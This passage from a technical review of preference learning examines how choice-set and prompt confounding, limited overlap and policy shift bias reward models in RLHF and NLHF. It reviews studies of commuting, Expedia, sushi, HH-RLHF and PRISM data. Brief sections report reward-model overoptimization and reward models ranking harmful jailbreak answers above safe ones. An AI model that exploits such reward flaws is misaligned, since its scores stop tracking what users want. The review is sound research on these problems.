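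Average utility doesn't depend on the mix either, and Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural goal for a policy that serves everyone. But anonymous comparisons don't determine average utility. Suppose 20% of people pick x over y with probability 0.9 and the other 80% pick it with probability 0.4. Overall, x wins half the time, but its average utility is higher than y's by 0.2 × 2.20 − 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.11. Swapping x and y gives another population in which x also wins half the time but has the lower average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two types of people, any method's estimate of average reward can be arbitrarily far off, even with unlimited data.

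Collecting more information from each person can help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people exist and how common they are. The developer could then calculate average utility directly. Response times may also help. In an experiment where people judged the angles of bars on a screen, Xing found that response times carried some information about how large a difference was, while single choices carried almost none.

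Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, changing the mix of comparisons cannot reverse a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers x to y, x does at least as well as y against every other rival, so its Borda count is higher whatever the pool contains. A real reward model may not preserve unanimous preferences. According to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a reward model that adds up weighted features of the text can rank y above x even when every rater prefers x. This can happen because the same weights must also fit many other comparisons.

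### A method without scores

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids the compromise between pairs by not using scores. It starts from the share of people who prefer each response to each of the others, and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Such a policy always exists, although it may need to mix several responses. In the first example, that policy always gives response A, which beats both B and D. The number of comparisons of each pair affects only how precisely the developer knows the shares.

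Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. This holds for any mix of pairs, including correlated ones, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. NLHF therefore solves the problem that makes RLHF's loss unbounded, but it doesn't maximize average utility, because some loss is unavoidable.

The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that gives different groups of users different mixtures of responses. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF.

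In practice, NLHF loses some of its independence from the mix. Developers can't measure the share for every pair of possible texts, so they estimate most of the shares. They first fit a preference model to the dataset by maximum likelihood, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes. This model takes both responses as input and doesn't have to assign each one a score, so it can represent loops. But if it can't match every pair, its errors again depend on which pairs are common. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also notes that exact copies don't affect the ideal solution, but approximate ones can.

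NLHF also does not protect against confounding. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the share NLHF needs as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other. Gölz and colleagues also draw users at random in their proof, independently of the pairs they see. Brodkey and colleagues let the choice of pair depend on what the system knows about a user, but not on any remaining differences in users' tastes.

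If this condition fails, NLHF uses the confounded shares without correcting them. In the earlier example, tea, coffee and water formed a cycle because a different group of people saw each pair. NLHF would then serve each drink a third of the time, even if most people would have chosen tea over both of the others.

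## Odd choices in travel, hotel and shopping data: context effects or confounding?

Real choice data contain patterns as odd as those in the invented examples about pets and drinks. Commuters in San Francisco appear more likely to drive alone if they can also cycle. Customers of the travel site Expedia appear to mind high prices less when the hotels on their list have more stars. Either pattern could be a real context effect or a result of confounding.

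The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Handing out free bicycles in a city will put more cars on the road if being able to cycle makes commuters more inclined to drive alone, but not if the commuters who could cycle simply differed from the rest.

### Commuters in San Francisco

The commuting data come from a 1990 household survey and cover 5,029 trips from home to work. The survey recorded how people traveled, and researchers later worked out which other options each commuter had. According to *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* (Koppelman and Bhat, 2006), driving alone counted as an option if the commuter had a license and the household had a vehicle. Sharing a ride was an option for everyone, and public transport depended on where the commuter lived and worked. Cycling was an option for trips under 12 miles and walking for trips under 4 miles, limits based on the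 longest distances anyone in the data had cycled or walked.

These rules must be incomplete. They imply that anyone who could walk could also cycle. Cycling was available for 34.6% of the trips and walking for 29.4%, so only 5.2%, or about 260 trips, should have had cycling without walking. But Tomlinson and colleagues found at least 829, so some other criterion must have ruled out cycling on many short trips. The sample rows in TFResource's *Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models* include a commuter with an 8.6-minute drive and no bicycle option, although covering 12 miles in that time would mean averaging 84 miles an hour. If the missing criterion was, say, owning a bicycle, the choice sets depend on the commuters' tastes even more closely than the published rules suggest.

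Tomlinson and colleagues compared two groups of these commuters. One group of 1,661 people could drive alone, share a car with one other person, share with several, or take public transport, and 72% drove alone. The other group of 829 had the same options plus a bicycle, and 83% drove alone. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 million samples. The difference violates regularity, so no fixed mixture of logit choosers can explain it. A similar survey of shopping trips also violates regularity (p = 0.005). Distance may explain the commuting result. The group without the bicycle option includes people who live more than 12 miles from work, and a long journey gives them more reason to share a car or take public transport.

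Tomlinson and colleagues tested for confounding by fitting models with and without covariates and context effects. The table shows how much each addition improved the log-likelihood.

| Terms added to the model | Commuting | Shopping trips | Expedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates alone | 883 | 343 | 1,218 |
| Context effects alone | 85 | 96 | 2,345 |
| Context effects, with covariates already included | 20 | 29 | 2,294 |

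Without covariates, the context effects were highly significant in both San Francisco surveys (p below 10⁻¹⁰). With covariates, the reported p-values rose to 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping, as would be expected from confounding.

The commuting result is less clear-cut than a p-value of 0.08 suggests. With six ways to travel, the context model has 30 terms for the effect of one option on another. These replace six baseline utilities, so the model has 24 more parameters overall. Under the standard test, a gain of 20 from 24 parameters has a p-value of about 0.02, so some context effect may remain, or some difference between commuters that the covariates missed. But even useless parameters improve the fit by about half a unit each, so chance alone would account for a gain of about 12. Covariates reduced the gain beyond those 12 from 73 to 8.

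Adjusting for the covariates could also have removed part of a real context effect. Nobody with a 15-mile commute has the bicycle option, so the data can't show how such a person would travel with and without it. Still, confounding seems more likely, because it is hard to see why being able to cycle would make someone drive alone, and the two groups of commuters probably differ in other ways.

### Hotel searches on Expedia

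In the Expedia data, covariates made almost no difference to the context effects. The data contain 276,593 bookings, each from a list of up to 38 hotels. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, had already analyzed them with a model called the linear context logit, which gives hotel i the utility

uᵢ = yᵢ · (θ + A ȳ_C).

Here yᵢ lists the hotel's features: its price, star rating, review score, location score and whether it is on promotion. θ holds the weight of each feature, and ȳ_C is the average of the features over the hotels on the list. The matrix A sets how much these averages change the weights. Tomlinson and Benson found, for example, that high prices put customers off less when the average star rating was higher. They cautioned that this may be because people searching for five-star hotels are not looking for the cheapest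 rooms.

The covariates describe details of the search, such as the number of children and the length of the stay, but reveal little about how much luxury a customer wants. The remaining context effects could therefore be real or could reflect what the covariates leave out. To address this, Tomlinson and colleagues used IPW, estimating each list's propensity from its average features. Weighting made the price coefficient much less negative in all four models and shrank the price-related context effects, but did not eliminate them.

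Confounding would explain both changes. Suppose a customer wants a four-star hotel near the beach. If Expedia shows only hotels like that, the customer will probably book the cheapest one and seem to care about little except price. If it shows a random list, the cheapest option might be a two-star hotel beside a highway, and the same customer would pay more to avoid it.

The correction requires choice set ignorability, which is doubtful here. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) explains that travel sites' ranking algorithms can also use a customer's past purchases. Only about 7,500 of the 166,036 Expedia searches in Ursu's sample include purchase history.

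Tomlinson and colleagues also argue that weighting makes the bookings much more consistent with rational choice. The log-likelihood of their simplest model rose from −839,499 to −786,653, a gain 15 times as large as the gap between their simplest and most complex models. But these two numbers measure the fit to different mixes of lists. The average loss per booking fell from 3.04 to 2.84, and a change in list length could produce a similar drop. Guessing at random gives a loss of log 30 = 3.40 on a list of 30 hotels and log 10 = 2.30 on a list of 10. If weighting moved 17% of the total weight from lists of 30 to lists of 10, the loss would fall by 0.19 even if every customer picked a hotel at random. The published results don't rule out such a shift.

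Comparing models under the same weights avoids the problem. Adding context effects to the simplest model improved the weighted log-likelihood by 1,883, compared with 2,345 without weights. Most of the apparent context effect therefore remained after weighting, although it could still be due to confounding that the estimated propensities didn't capture.

### Hotel lists in random order

Choices from random lists would be a better test. Tomlinson and colleagues report having none for Expedia, but the public dataset they used comes close, because it includes an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order instead of its usual ranking. Ursu found that 31% of the searches were randomly ordered.

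The experiment showed that the effect of a hotel's position had been confounded. Under Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks, and a larger share of those clicks led to a booking. In random order, hotels near the top still got more clicks, but the share that led to a booking was about the same at every position. A high position therefore attracts attention but doesn't make people like a hotel more. Top hotels got more bookings per click under the usual ranking because Expedia puts suitable hotels there. Ursu estimated that moving up one place was worth $2.64 on average, whereas earlier studies without random rankings gave estimates as high as $35.

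Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) used 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches and found that cheaper hotels gain more clicks and bookings from a higher position in the list. In a choice model that ignores this order, part of the effect can look like a dislike of high prices.

An analyst could fit models with and without context effects to the ordinary searches, then check which better predicts bookings from searches with randomly ordered results. When a destination has more hotels than fit on a page, random ordering also makes the first page a random selection. But where few hotels had rooms, everyone saw the same ones and only the order was random. Ursu's sample also includes only 3,930 bookings from randomly ordered lists. Expedia left out searches without a click and oversampled those that ended in a booking, so the customers in the two groups may differ.

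### The choice set as a stand-in for the chooser

Without covariates, which many datasets lack, no statistical test can separate context effects from confounding. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the two explanations can even lead to the same model. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander designed the context-dependent random utility model (CDM) to detect real effects of the choice set. In the CDM, options raise or lower each other's utility.

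Now take an ordinary logit model with covariates, in which the utility of option i for chooser a is xₐ · γᵢ. Here xₐ lists the chooser's covariates, and γᵢ holds their weights for option i. If an analyst knows only which options the chooser saw, xₐ can be a row of ones and zeros recording whether each item was in the choice set. The utility becomes

uᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ, summing over every option j in C.

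This is the CDM, apart from a constant for each option that doesn't affect what the model can represent. In the fitted model for the pet example, the fish raises the dog's utility by 0.85 relative to the cat's. This could be because a fish makes dogs more appealing, or because people who see a fish are more often dog people. Both interpretations predict the same choices as long as the assignment mechanism stays the same. Their predictions differ only if somebody changes it, for example by offering everyone a fish.

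Tomlinson and colleagues prove a similar result for the linear context logit. Suppose that people's tastes x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ₀, and that an item with features y has utility x · y. A recommender system builds each person's list by drawing k items from a Gaussian distribution centered on that person's taste, with covariance Σ. The average of the list is then a noisy measurement of the person's taste, and Bayes' rule gives the expected taste of someone who saw list C:

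E[x | C] = θ + A ȳ_C, where A = Σ₀(Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹ and θ = (Σ/k)(Σ₀ + Σ/k)⁻¹μ.

Putting this expected taste into the utility gives exactly the linear context logit. For example, suppose luxury is the only feature, people's tastes for it have mean 0 and variance 1, and the luxury of the items drawn for each person has variance 5. With five hotels on each list, A is 1/(1 + 5/5) = 0.5, so someone whose list has an average luxury of 2 has an expected taste of 1. With 20 hotels, A rises to 0.8, because a person's taste can be estimated more precisely from a longer list. An analyst who took A for a context effect would conclude that luxurious lists make people want luxury, although the lists changed nobody's taste. The equivalence is only approximate for real data, because a group's average choice can differ from the choice of someone with the group's average taste.

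Tomlinson and Benson came across a real case of choice set confounding in a survey with 4,654 choices, each from a set of six hypothetical cars. The more trucks a set contained, the more people seemed to want a truck, and vans and station wagons showed the same pattern (p below 10⁻¹⁶ for each). The effects were so strong that the researchers looked up the survey's original description. The survey's designers had chosen cars similar to the one each household said it planned to buy next, so people who wanted trucks were shown more trucks. An influential earlier paper that used the data had not mentioned this.

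### Grouping shoppers by what they looked at

If choice sets are correlated with tastes, an analyst can use them to sort people into types. Suppose a site shows one user two romantic films and another user two dramas. Knowing nothing else about them, we would guess that the first user is more likely than the second to choose a romance over a drama.

Tomlinson and colleagues turn this idea into a method. They make a table with a row for each chooser and a column for each item, and enter a 1 wherever the item was in the chooser's set. They then use spectral co-clustering to group choosers who saw similar items, and fit a separate logit model to each group. The method can predict how those choosers would respond to different sets, but it can't make predictions for people who aren't in the data.

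They prove that the types can be recovered under certain conditions. There are k types of both choosers and items, and a chooser's set includes each item of the same type with probability p and each other item with probability q. With n choosers and items in total, and at least s of each in every type, an algorithm identifies everyone's type with probability at least 1 − δ if n is large enough and

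s(p − q)² > c · k · (n/s + log(n/δ)).

The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant c. The condition is easier to meet when there are few types, each type is large, and people see many more items of their own type than of other types.

Tomlinson and colleagues tried the method on shopping sessions from the YooChoose dataset. They treated each purchase as a choice from everything the shopper had clicked on in that session, and sorted items into 29 categories. With 2 to 10 groups of shoppers, their method fitted the data much better than using random groups of the same sizes. It also fitted better than a mixed logit, which estimates the groups from purchases alone.

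The recovery theorem probably doesn't cover this case. Each of the 29 categories had at least 100 purchases, so there were at least 2,900 choices. With two types, the smaller one can contain at most 14 categories. Even if shoppers looked only at categories of their own type, and at all of them, the theorem's condition would hold only if c were below about 0.03.

The better fit also doesn't show that the method removed confounding. The groups depend only on what people looked at, so fitting a separate model to each group is another way of letting preferences vary with the choice set, and real context effects could improve the fit too. These shoppers also put together their own choice sets, and they may have decided what to buy before doing so. For example, someone who visits the site to buy a football will click on sports equipment and then buy some. A test on randomly assigned sets could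 show whether the groups capture lasting tastes, but the YooChoose data contain no such sets.

### Decoys and sushi

Experiments provide the best evidence that some context effects are real, because the experimenter decides who sees which options. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 students to choose among products in six categories, each described by two attributes. In one case, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and scored 50 for quality, and another cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and scored 40. The decoy was plainly worse than the first beer but not the second, which cost more.

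Adding a decoy raised the share of students who picked the product it resembled by about 9 percentage points on average. That share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons between matched groups, violating regularity. The researchers also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The share picking the favored product was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them. Differences in taste between people can't explain this smaller effect, because the same students made both sets of choices.

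Later experiments suggest that decoys work only under narrow conditions. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that experimenters have studied only people who were nearly indifferent between the main options. According to *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023), it is still unclear why the effect arises only in particular domains.

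Random choice sets rule out confounding, but an apparent context effect can still have other explanations. Tomlinson and Benson analyzed a Japanese survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a list of 100. People whose selection was oilier seemed more averse to oily sushi (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶). This could be a real context effect, but a mixture of tastes could also produce it. If some people love oily fish and others avoid it, additional oily options mainly compete for the same people, as the red and blue buses competed for the same riders. When Tomlinson and Benson allowed for groups with different tastes, adding context effects no longer improved the fit significantly at their threshold of 0.001.

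## Raters who write their own prompts

Each person in the sushi survey got randomly drawn options, but chatbot users partly create their own choice sets. Someone who asks about tax law gets two answers about tax law. Confounding can therefore arise without a recommender system if people who ask different questions also like different kinds of answers.

### The prompt as part of the treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count the prompt as part of the treatment, along with its two responses. They list three conditions under which the people who judge a pair prefer each response as often as the whole population would. These are positivity, ignorability (which they call unconfoundedness), and consistency, which means that the recorded label is the person's potential outcome for the texts they saw.

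Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness concerns who rates the texts, not what the texts contain. It fails if some trait affects both the prompts people write and the answers they like. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, which they also tend to prefer.

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are doctors, but 80 of the 100 people who ask a certain question about drug interactions are doctors. Doctors prefer the more technical of two answers 90% of the time, and lay users prefer it 20% of the time. The technical answer wins 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 comparisons. It would win only 23.5% of comparisons if a random sample of all users judged the same pair.

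The 76% figure is right if the same mix of people will keep asking this question, because the assistant should please them and 76% is the share who would choose the technical answer. It becomes misleading if the company puts the assistant into an app for patients. It can also mislead if the reward model applies the preference for jargon to questions that mostly lay users ask. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it can learn different preferences for different kinds of questions, but only if it can distinguish those kinds.

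If the data record who is a doctor, the developer can estimate each group's preferences separately. The conditions then have to hold within each group, so lay users must have some chance of seeing the questions that doctors usually ask.

### Overlap in features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap in features rather than in whole texts, a condition they call latent positivity. Every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of appearing. Some features describe the prompt, such as its topic, and others describe the response given the prompt, such as whether it is correct.

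A prompt's features affect what makes a response good. A summary should usually be more concise than a story, so comparisons of stories can't show the best length for a summary. Some combinations of features are also rare, such as informal answers to work-related prompts or answers that are both short and complete.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of rare combinations using UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated new labels with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the labels.

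| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the two scores conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Only pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better show how much each quality counts. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so ordinary training data are closest to the third column. This loss of accuracy comes from selection by content, not confounding, since one rule produced all the labels. More data would reduce it because the informative pairs are rare but not absent.

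Some features rarely appear in the responses that raters see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 21 language models answer everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%. Models usually learned to express chosen values when trained on the diverse sets, but barely did when trained on ordinary ones. A language model picked the preferred answers in these training experiments, so they test what models can learn from the choice sets, not what people want.

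### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The most direct experiment on raters' aims uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response to an ordinary request for help. In the other half, they chose the more harmless response to an attempt to elicit harmful behavior. Anthropic asked for the two kinds of judgment separately, so the type of prompt indicates the rater's objective.

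Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for how each pair would compare under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used both kinds of labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The share of comparisons in which the objective matched the prompt type ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They trained three reward models, each of which received the objective but not the prompt type:

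- The base model takes the objective as an extra input alongside a numerical representation of the text.
- The multihead model first computes features from the text alone, then calculates a separate score for each objective from those features.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the features. Training rewards features that make the guess fail, so that the model doesn't rely on the prompt type as a stand-in for the objective.

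The table gives accuracy on new comparisons. In the first three columns of results, the objective doesn't match the prompt type, for example when someone interested in helpfulness judges responses to a harmful request.

| Matches in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
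| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the objective always matched the prompt type, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model did worst, so a better architecture could not make up for the missing comparisons. When 10% of comparisons were mismatched, however, it recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost, while the base model recovered about a fifth. Accuracy on matched comparisons was highest when the objective was most strongly tied to the prompt type, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

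This experiment tests a lack of overlap more than hidden confounding. The models received each rater's objective, which real users rarely state. The mismatched labels were synthetic, and errors in them may explain some of the low accuracy. The instructions to raters also tied prompts completely to objectives, and people's own habits would rarely produce so strong a link.

Earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained reward models on the same data without giving them the objective. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks. Adding the helpfulness comparisons raised this to 25.1%. Hidden objectives can make a reward model less safe, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the link between objectives and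 prompts, because the two objectives would conflict even if raters had received prompts at random.

### What real users ask and prefer

Few datasets record who wrote each prompt, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does. It contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts to 21 language models and rated the responses. The researchers sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what they asked about. They found that 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about travel and elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

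The link was weak, though, since in 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. The researchers also used these clusters to compare people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the prompt was effectively fixed.

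In real data, therefore, who people are affects both what they ask and what they like, so both conditions for confounding are present. The size of the bias depends on how closely what people ask is related to what they like, which these results don't measure. Demographics may also miss the traits that matter most, such as expertise or the reason for asking. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss values and controversies in most conversations, so the pattern may differ in everyday use.

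The same problem affects rankings of language models. Kirk and colleagues point out that if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike GPT-4. The researchers also found that GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where users also write their own prompts. The two groups of people differed in what they asked, their backgrounds and their incentives, so we can't tell from the rankings alone which difference was responsible.

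For the follow-up study *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years later. The researchers had trained one language model on everyone's pooled ratings and a personalized model that also learned a short numerical code for each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the model it started from, and the personalized model 5.8 points above that same starting model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that prompts partly sort users by preference, so a pooled model can learn the tastes that go with each kind of prompt.

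This would be the harmless case, in which the model learns to please the people who ask each question. But the study couldn't have detected the harmful case, because participants wrote their own prompts in both training and testing. The gap between the models may also be small because there was little data on each person. Much of the pooled model's advantage came from writing longer answers.

### Assistants that adapt to the user

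An assistant without memory draws its responses to a given prompt from the same distribution for everyone. People who type the same prompt therefore have the same chance of seeing any given pair of responses, so confounding can't arise among them. This no longer holds when the assistant personalizes its responses. According to Kirk and colleagues, personalization is now a standard feature of AI services, which typically add information about the user to the model's instructions.

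Suppose 100 people ask how to poach an egg. Half of them prefer short answers and pick a short one over a long one 90% of the time. The other half prefer long answers and pick the short one 10% of the time. If all 100 compared a short answer with a long one, the short answer would win 50% of the time. But an assistant with memory gives two short answers to 40 of the people who prefer short ones, and two long answers to 20 of the people who prefer long ones. That leaves 10 people who prefer short answers and 30 who prefer long ones to compare a short answer with a long one. The short answer wins 9 + 3 = 12 of these 40 comparisons, or 30%.

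As with a recommender system, a company can correct for this if it logs what the assistant knew about each user. A dataset that contains only prompts, responses and labels doesn't allow the correction.

Users can also choose which model to use, for reasons that no log records. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates it highly. Their solution starts with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The ratings from this experiment show how users on average would rate an output m for a prompt x, written r*(x, m). The researchers then rerun each model on stored prompts and average the predicted ratings. The value of model a for prompt x is

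q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], where M is an output that model a writes for x.

This estimate is valid without the confounded log, though the log can make it less noisy. Only the model is randomized, so users still judge answers to their own questions. The method assumes that a user's hidden traits don't affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed. Jin and Syrgkanis note that this assumption fails in repeated or adaptive interactions. Memory would therefore make the method invalid unless the stored prompt includes everything the assistant remembered.

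They tested the approach on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, with a language model as judge and four simulated types of user. They measured how far the recommended model's summary fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shortfall was 0.0128 with 2,000 log records alone, 0.0170 with 20 randomized ratings alone, and 0.0121 with 200 randomized ratings alone. So a few hundred randomized ratings could replace a much larger log, but the log did nearly as well despite the confounding. Because they built the logs themselves, the test doesn't show how serious the confounding is among real users.

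### Assigning prompts at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as assigning prompts and responses at random across a representative population. Random assignment breaks the link between the prompt and the rater's traits, including traits nobody recorded. Raters would still disagree, but their disagreement would no longer depend on who wrote which prompt.

The drawback of random assignment is that raters judge answers to questions they didn't ask and may not understand. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of responses to their own prompts, while hired raters may not know the topic. The developers of HelpSteer3-Preference required a relevant degree for science tasks, accepting a link between rater and prompt to get competent judgments. Random assignment can also measure something other than what the developer intended. In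 the drug interaction example, it gives a share of 23.5%, based mostly on people who would never have asked the question. If the data record who is a doctor, though, the developer can weight the two groups' shares of 90% and 20% to match any expected audience.

Users' own labels have a different weakness because some people click carelessly. Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from two models of different quality and keeping the labels of users who choose the better model often enough. Their main analysis assumes that the better model's average win rate is the same for every user's prompts. Suppose that rate is 70%, but one careful user asks questions that both models answer almost equally well and picks the better model 55% of the time. Their formula gives that user an attentiveness score of (0.55 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter might discard careful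 judgments because of what the user asked. They suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

Developers don't have to assign every prompt at random. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the adversarial model recovered about half of its lost accuracy with 10% mismatches and three-quarters with 20%. The labels were synthetic, but the results suggest that giving raters a modest share of other people's prompts could help a lot. Developers could most easily start with everyday topics. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 15,000 people in five countries 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60, on subjects such as travel and writing.

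They also built Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which paid raters judged responses to shared prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. An analyst could fit a reward model to the raters' own prompts and test it on the shared ones, provided that raters' tastes did not affect which shared prompts they received. This would come closer to measuring confounding among real people than the experiments with synthetic labels, although differences in topic could also lower the model's accuracy.

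Raters can also explain their choices, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend as a way to uncover hidden objectives. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested the idea on agents' behavior, with reasons such as "avoids collisions". Training the reward model to focus on features related to the stated reason raised its accuracy by up to 1.5 times when misleading correlations in the training data no longer held. Chatbot users may find it harder to say why they prefer an answer, and their reasons still don't show how they would judge questions they never ask.

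## Responses written by one model: does the learned reward mislead another?

A policy that writes responses the same way for every rater is not a confounder, but it determines which pairs are common. That can change the learned reward if no single set of scores fits every pair, or if the data contain too few responses of some kind to score them reliably.

RLHF makes both problems likely, because training makes the policy write quite differently from the one whose responses the raters compared. The reward model's scores often keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, a failure known as overoptimization. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama attribute this to the change in the responses and try to correct it by reweighting the old comparisons (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

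### Why the best fit changes with the policy

Let π¹ be the policy that wrote the compared responses and πⁱ the policy at a later point in training. L(θ; π) is the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ when both responses in each pair come from π. Let θ° minimize this loss for π¹ and θ* minimize it for πⁱ. With unlimited comparisons of the old responses, ordinary fitting reaches the loss of θ°. By the definition of θ*,

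L(θ°; πⁱ) ≥ L(θ*; πⁱ).

If the two sides differ, more comparisons of old responses won't remove the difference. The reward model is then an inconsistent estimate of the one needed for the new policy. Because its scores guide changes to the policy, training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data and computation.

The earlier example with responses A, B and D shows how this can happen. Most people prefer A to B, but the fitted reward model ranks A first only if A–B pairs are more than three times as common as each of the other pairs. Suppose the old policy writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and D 60%. For every 100 comparisons of A with B, there are 300 of A with D and 300 of B with D, so the fitted model ranks B above A. A later policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and D only 10%, which makes A–B pairs 4.5 times as common as each of the others. A reward model fitted to these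 pairs would rank A above B, but the old one would still push the later policy from A towards B.

### Weighting the old comparisons

Under the old policy, the probability of a record in which response y beats response y′ for prompt x is proportional to

P(x) · π¹(y | x) · π¹(y′ | x) · P(y beats y′ | x).

Under the new policy, πⁱ replaces π¹ and everything else stays the same. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels the prompt and the raters' preferences, leaving

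w = [πⁱ(y | x) / π¹(y | x)] · [πⁱ(y′ | x) / π¹(y′ | x)].

Multiplying each comparison's loss by w makes the expected loss on the old data equal to the expected loss on pairs from the new policy. In the example, an A–B pair gets a weight of (0.45/0.20)² = 5.06, and a pair that includes D gets 2.25 × (0.10/0.60) = 0.375. The 100, 300 and 300 comparisons then count as 506, 112.5 and 112.5, which restores the ratio of 4.5 to 1. Reweighting requires no new responses or labels, but it doesn't change the existing labels, so any confounding in them remains.

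Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is consistent if the weights are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R + W · c · √((2/N) · log(2/δ)).

N is the number of comparisons, and c is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R measures how flexible the reward model is and normally shrinks as N grows. W is the largest weight, which can be very large. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to write each token (a word or part of a word) in two responses of 106 tokens each, the pair's weight is about 600 million.

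### Weighting by the current policy alone

An earlier method, *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), uses only the numerator of this ratio. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is a reference model and β is a constant. *WPO* multiplies each comparison's loss by π(y | x) · π(y′ | x), the probability that the current policy would write both responses.

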